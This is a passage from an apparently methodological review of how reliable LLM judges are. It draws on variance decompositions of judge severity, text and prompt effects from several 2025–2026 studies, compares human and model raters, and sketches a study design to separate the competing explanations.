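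Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same thing with SummEval's 16 summarising systems. Using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and ten articles raised the reliability of the systems' scores from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Low reliability doesn't prove that a judge is poor. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points, with a known correct verdict for every point. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same as Haiku. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed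 in quality.

It is also possible to decompose the errors instead of the scores, if there is an outside standard. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. They compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and decomposed the squared differences:

| Source of variation in the error | Share |
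|---|---|
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Model × criterion × lesson | 19% |
| Model × prompt × lesson | 14% |
| Four-way interaction and randomness | 24% |

Each of the other sources accounted for 8% or less. Hardy and Kim conclude that much of the error is shared by all the models, so switching models or prompts won't reliably fix it. The decomposition is weak evidence for this, because its largest components all involve particular models. An error of the same size in every rating would only raise the average error and would not appear in any component. Their other results are better evidence. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with expert ratings, and when three models all agreed on a lesson, their ratings often matched the pupils' progress even less well.

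### Why the shares differ between studies

Variance shares describe a particular set of texts and judges. The table compares Sunkavalli's essays with Boustanifar and Mansouri's earnings calls and with two benchmarks from Zhu and colleagues. One is MT-Bench, and the other is MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health conversations. For both benchmarks, the figures are for answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6:

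| Scores | Texts | Judge severity | Particular responses and randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Earnings calls, average of 13 measures | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| MT-Bench | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| MindEval | 3% | 70% | 27% |

#### The choice of texts

Severity has a much larger share of the variance on MindEval than on MT-Bench, only partly because MindEval's texts differ less. After adjusting for the length of each scale, the variance from severity was nearly twice as large on MindEval, and the variance from particular responses and randomness was less than half as large. The variance from the texts was almost zero, because all the MindEval scenarios test the same skills with different simulated patients. If the MT-Bench texts hadn't differed, severity's share there would have risen from 26% to 34%. A researcher can therefore raise or lower severity's share by choosing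 texts that are more or less alike.

The share of variance that comes from the texts also depends on what is being measured. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, it was 74% for sentiment but only 4% for the share of specific words. The instructions for the second measure were unusually precise, but a precise rule doesn't produce agreement if the judges can't carry it out. The models had to count terms such as names and dates, then divide by the length of the text, and their figures for the length ranged from about a tenth of the true word count to more than twice it. When the researchers substituted the true word count, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

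Averaging all seven models gave a mean rank reliability of 0.84 across the 13 measures and a mean absolute reliability of 0.72. The averaged scores were reliable enough to rank companies on most measures, but their level still depended on which models were in the panel.

#### Single scores and averages

A source that accounts for little of the variance in single scores can account for most of the variance in an average, because averaging over more texts doesn't reduce the effect of a judge's severity. If one randomly chosen judge marked each of Sunkavalli's essays once, severity would account for about 96% of the variance in the average mark, compared with 17% of the variance in a single mark.

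This explains why judges account for a large share of the variance in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Three judges decided whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, and Messing decomposed the variance of the overall safety rate. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 43.8% of this variance, and differences in how they responded to particular replies accounted for 16.7%. Randomness between runs accounted for less than 0.5%, although it was large for individual replies.

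The effect of instruction wording on the average across judges accounted for less than 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A new wording must therefore have made some judges stricter relative to others.

#### What the scores compare

Most benchmarks compare systems rather than single texts. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of answers from 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt. On MT-Bench questions, only 4.5% of the variance came from differences between the systems. Among systems built on current frontier models, the share was 2.8%.

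With one judge, adding more questions can't raise the rank reliability of the systems' scores above this ceiling:

system / (system + (system × judge))

The interaction is a judge's lasting preference for particular systems. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for the full panel of nine judges, which included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for the panel's six current models.

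The scoring method also affected the results. Using MT-Bench's own prompt, ten-point scale and reference answers instead of a general rubric raised the systems' share of the variance from 4.8% to 8.4% on the same questions. When four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although the comparisons covered only 11 systems. However, a system won these comparisons 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

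#### Temperature and saved answers

Temperature mainly affects the run variance. In Sunkavalli's study, lowering it from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of that variance, depending on the judge.

Saved answers can also hide randomness. Anand found that the service relaying the calls had at first answered 99.8% of repeated calls with a copy of an earlier answer, which made the run variance look like zero. Anyone who measures self-agreement should check that each run produced a new answer.

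### People and models in one design

Few decompositions include human raters. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two trained people and seven models score the same 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. Half were stories based on pictures and half were replies to emails. The published components give these shares:

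| Source | Stories: people | Stories: models | Emails: people | Emails: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and tasks | 68% | 50% | 79% | 56% |
| Severity, overall or on one task | 13% | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Particular responses and randomness | 18% | 40% | 12% | 30% |

The models disagreed mostly about particular texts. Differences in severity accounted for a similar share of the variation among people and among models, whereas in Sunkavalli's study models differed in severity far more than people did. Two people are too few to estimate how much human raters vary, so this isn't strong evidence against Sunkavalli's finding. If two raters scored two tasks of each type, reliability would be 0.81 with people and 0.71 with models. A panel of one person and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models. The models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

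Anand's comparison on SummEval favours the LLM judges instead. The disagreement between raters about which summarising systems were better, divided by the variance between the systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The experts' ratio was higher than the LLM judges' even though the experts had revised their ratings after seeing each other's. The figure for crowd workers is uncertain because they found almost no difference between the systems.

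Whether people or models are more consistent therefore depends on the task and the raters. These comparisons also don't show how well the two groups agree with each other. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, measured this on SummEval with a Rasch model. It estimates the quality of each summary after correcting for the severity of the raters and the difficulty of each criterion. They fitted the model separately to eight people and to 17 small open models, then compared the two sets of estimates:

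| Human raters | LLM judges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts and five crowd workers | All 17 | 0.37 |
| Three experts and five crowd workers | Seven largest | 0.41 |
| Three experts | Seven largest | 0.69 |

Leaving out the ten smallest models raised the correlation by only 0.04, but leaving out the crowd workers raised it by another 0.28. The choice of human raters mattered far more than the choice of judges. SummEval is an extreme case, since its experts and crowd workers hardly agreed. The choice of judges might also have mattered more in a panel with stronger models.

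Cong and colleagues also measured the gaps between the ratings and the Rasch model's predictions. They called a rating task hard for a group if its gaps were larger than the group's median. Consistency was hard for the judges on 75% of summaries and for people on 51%, while coherence was hard for the judges on 35% and for people on 57%. Some of this difficulty may come from the Rasch model itself, which gives each summary a single quality level for all four criteria. A fluent summary with false statements would have large gaps even if every rater agreed about it.

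### A study that could separate the explanations

No decomposition described here varies all the proposed causes at once. A study that did so could use 600 items, with 100 for each combination of three domains and two criteria. Six judges would score every item three times under each of two rubric wordings, with sampling on. The resulting 21,600 calls would cost about $90 at the average price Sunkavalli paid, or more if the judges wrote out their reasoning.

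The human ratings would cost much more. For each wording, the study would need 12 experts, four from each domain, and 12 lay raters. Each person would rate 150 items in one domain, so each item would get three expert and three lay ratings under each wording. Two weeks later, everyone would rate 30 of their items again. Each person should see only one wording, because they can't forget the first when they read the second. Experts and lay raters should also get the same pay, training and practice.

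Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Properties of the statistics | The same ratings rank the judges differently under different statistics, by more than sampling error |
| Random output | A judge's agreement with people varies between runs and rises clearly when the runs are combined |
| Strengths in a criterion or domain | One judge leads in one domain or criterion and another judge in a different one, and both leads reappear on new items |
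| Raters' expertise | Under the same wording, judges agree better with one group than the other, even after a correction for each group's self-agreement |
| Reading of the guidelines | People agree with each other more under the clearer wording, while their self-agreement stays about the same |

The repeated human ratings matter most for the last two rows. If lay raters often contradict their own earlier ratings, a judge's low agreement with them may be due to noise rather than different standards. If clearer wording raises raters' agreement with themselves as much as their agreement with each other, it may have helped unsure raters decide without removing any lasting difference in how they read the rubric.

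The researchers could also decompose the variance of the agreement figures. Each statistic would have 432 figures, one for every combination of judge, run, wording, rater group, domain and criterion. This would show directly how much of the variation in agreement comes from each source, which a decomposition of scores can't do.

Some of the components would still be rough estimates. In Kishore's example with three models, the estimated variance in severity was 0.08, but its 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 4.14. Six judges would narrow that interval, but not enough for precise claims about LLM judges in general. Two wordings can only show whether those two differ. Estimating the effect of wording in general would take more, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Each of the 432 figures would also come from only 100 items, so the researchers would need to resample the items and repeat the whole calculation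 to find out how much of the variation is sampling error.
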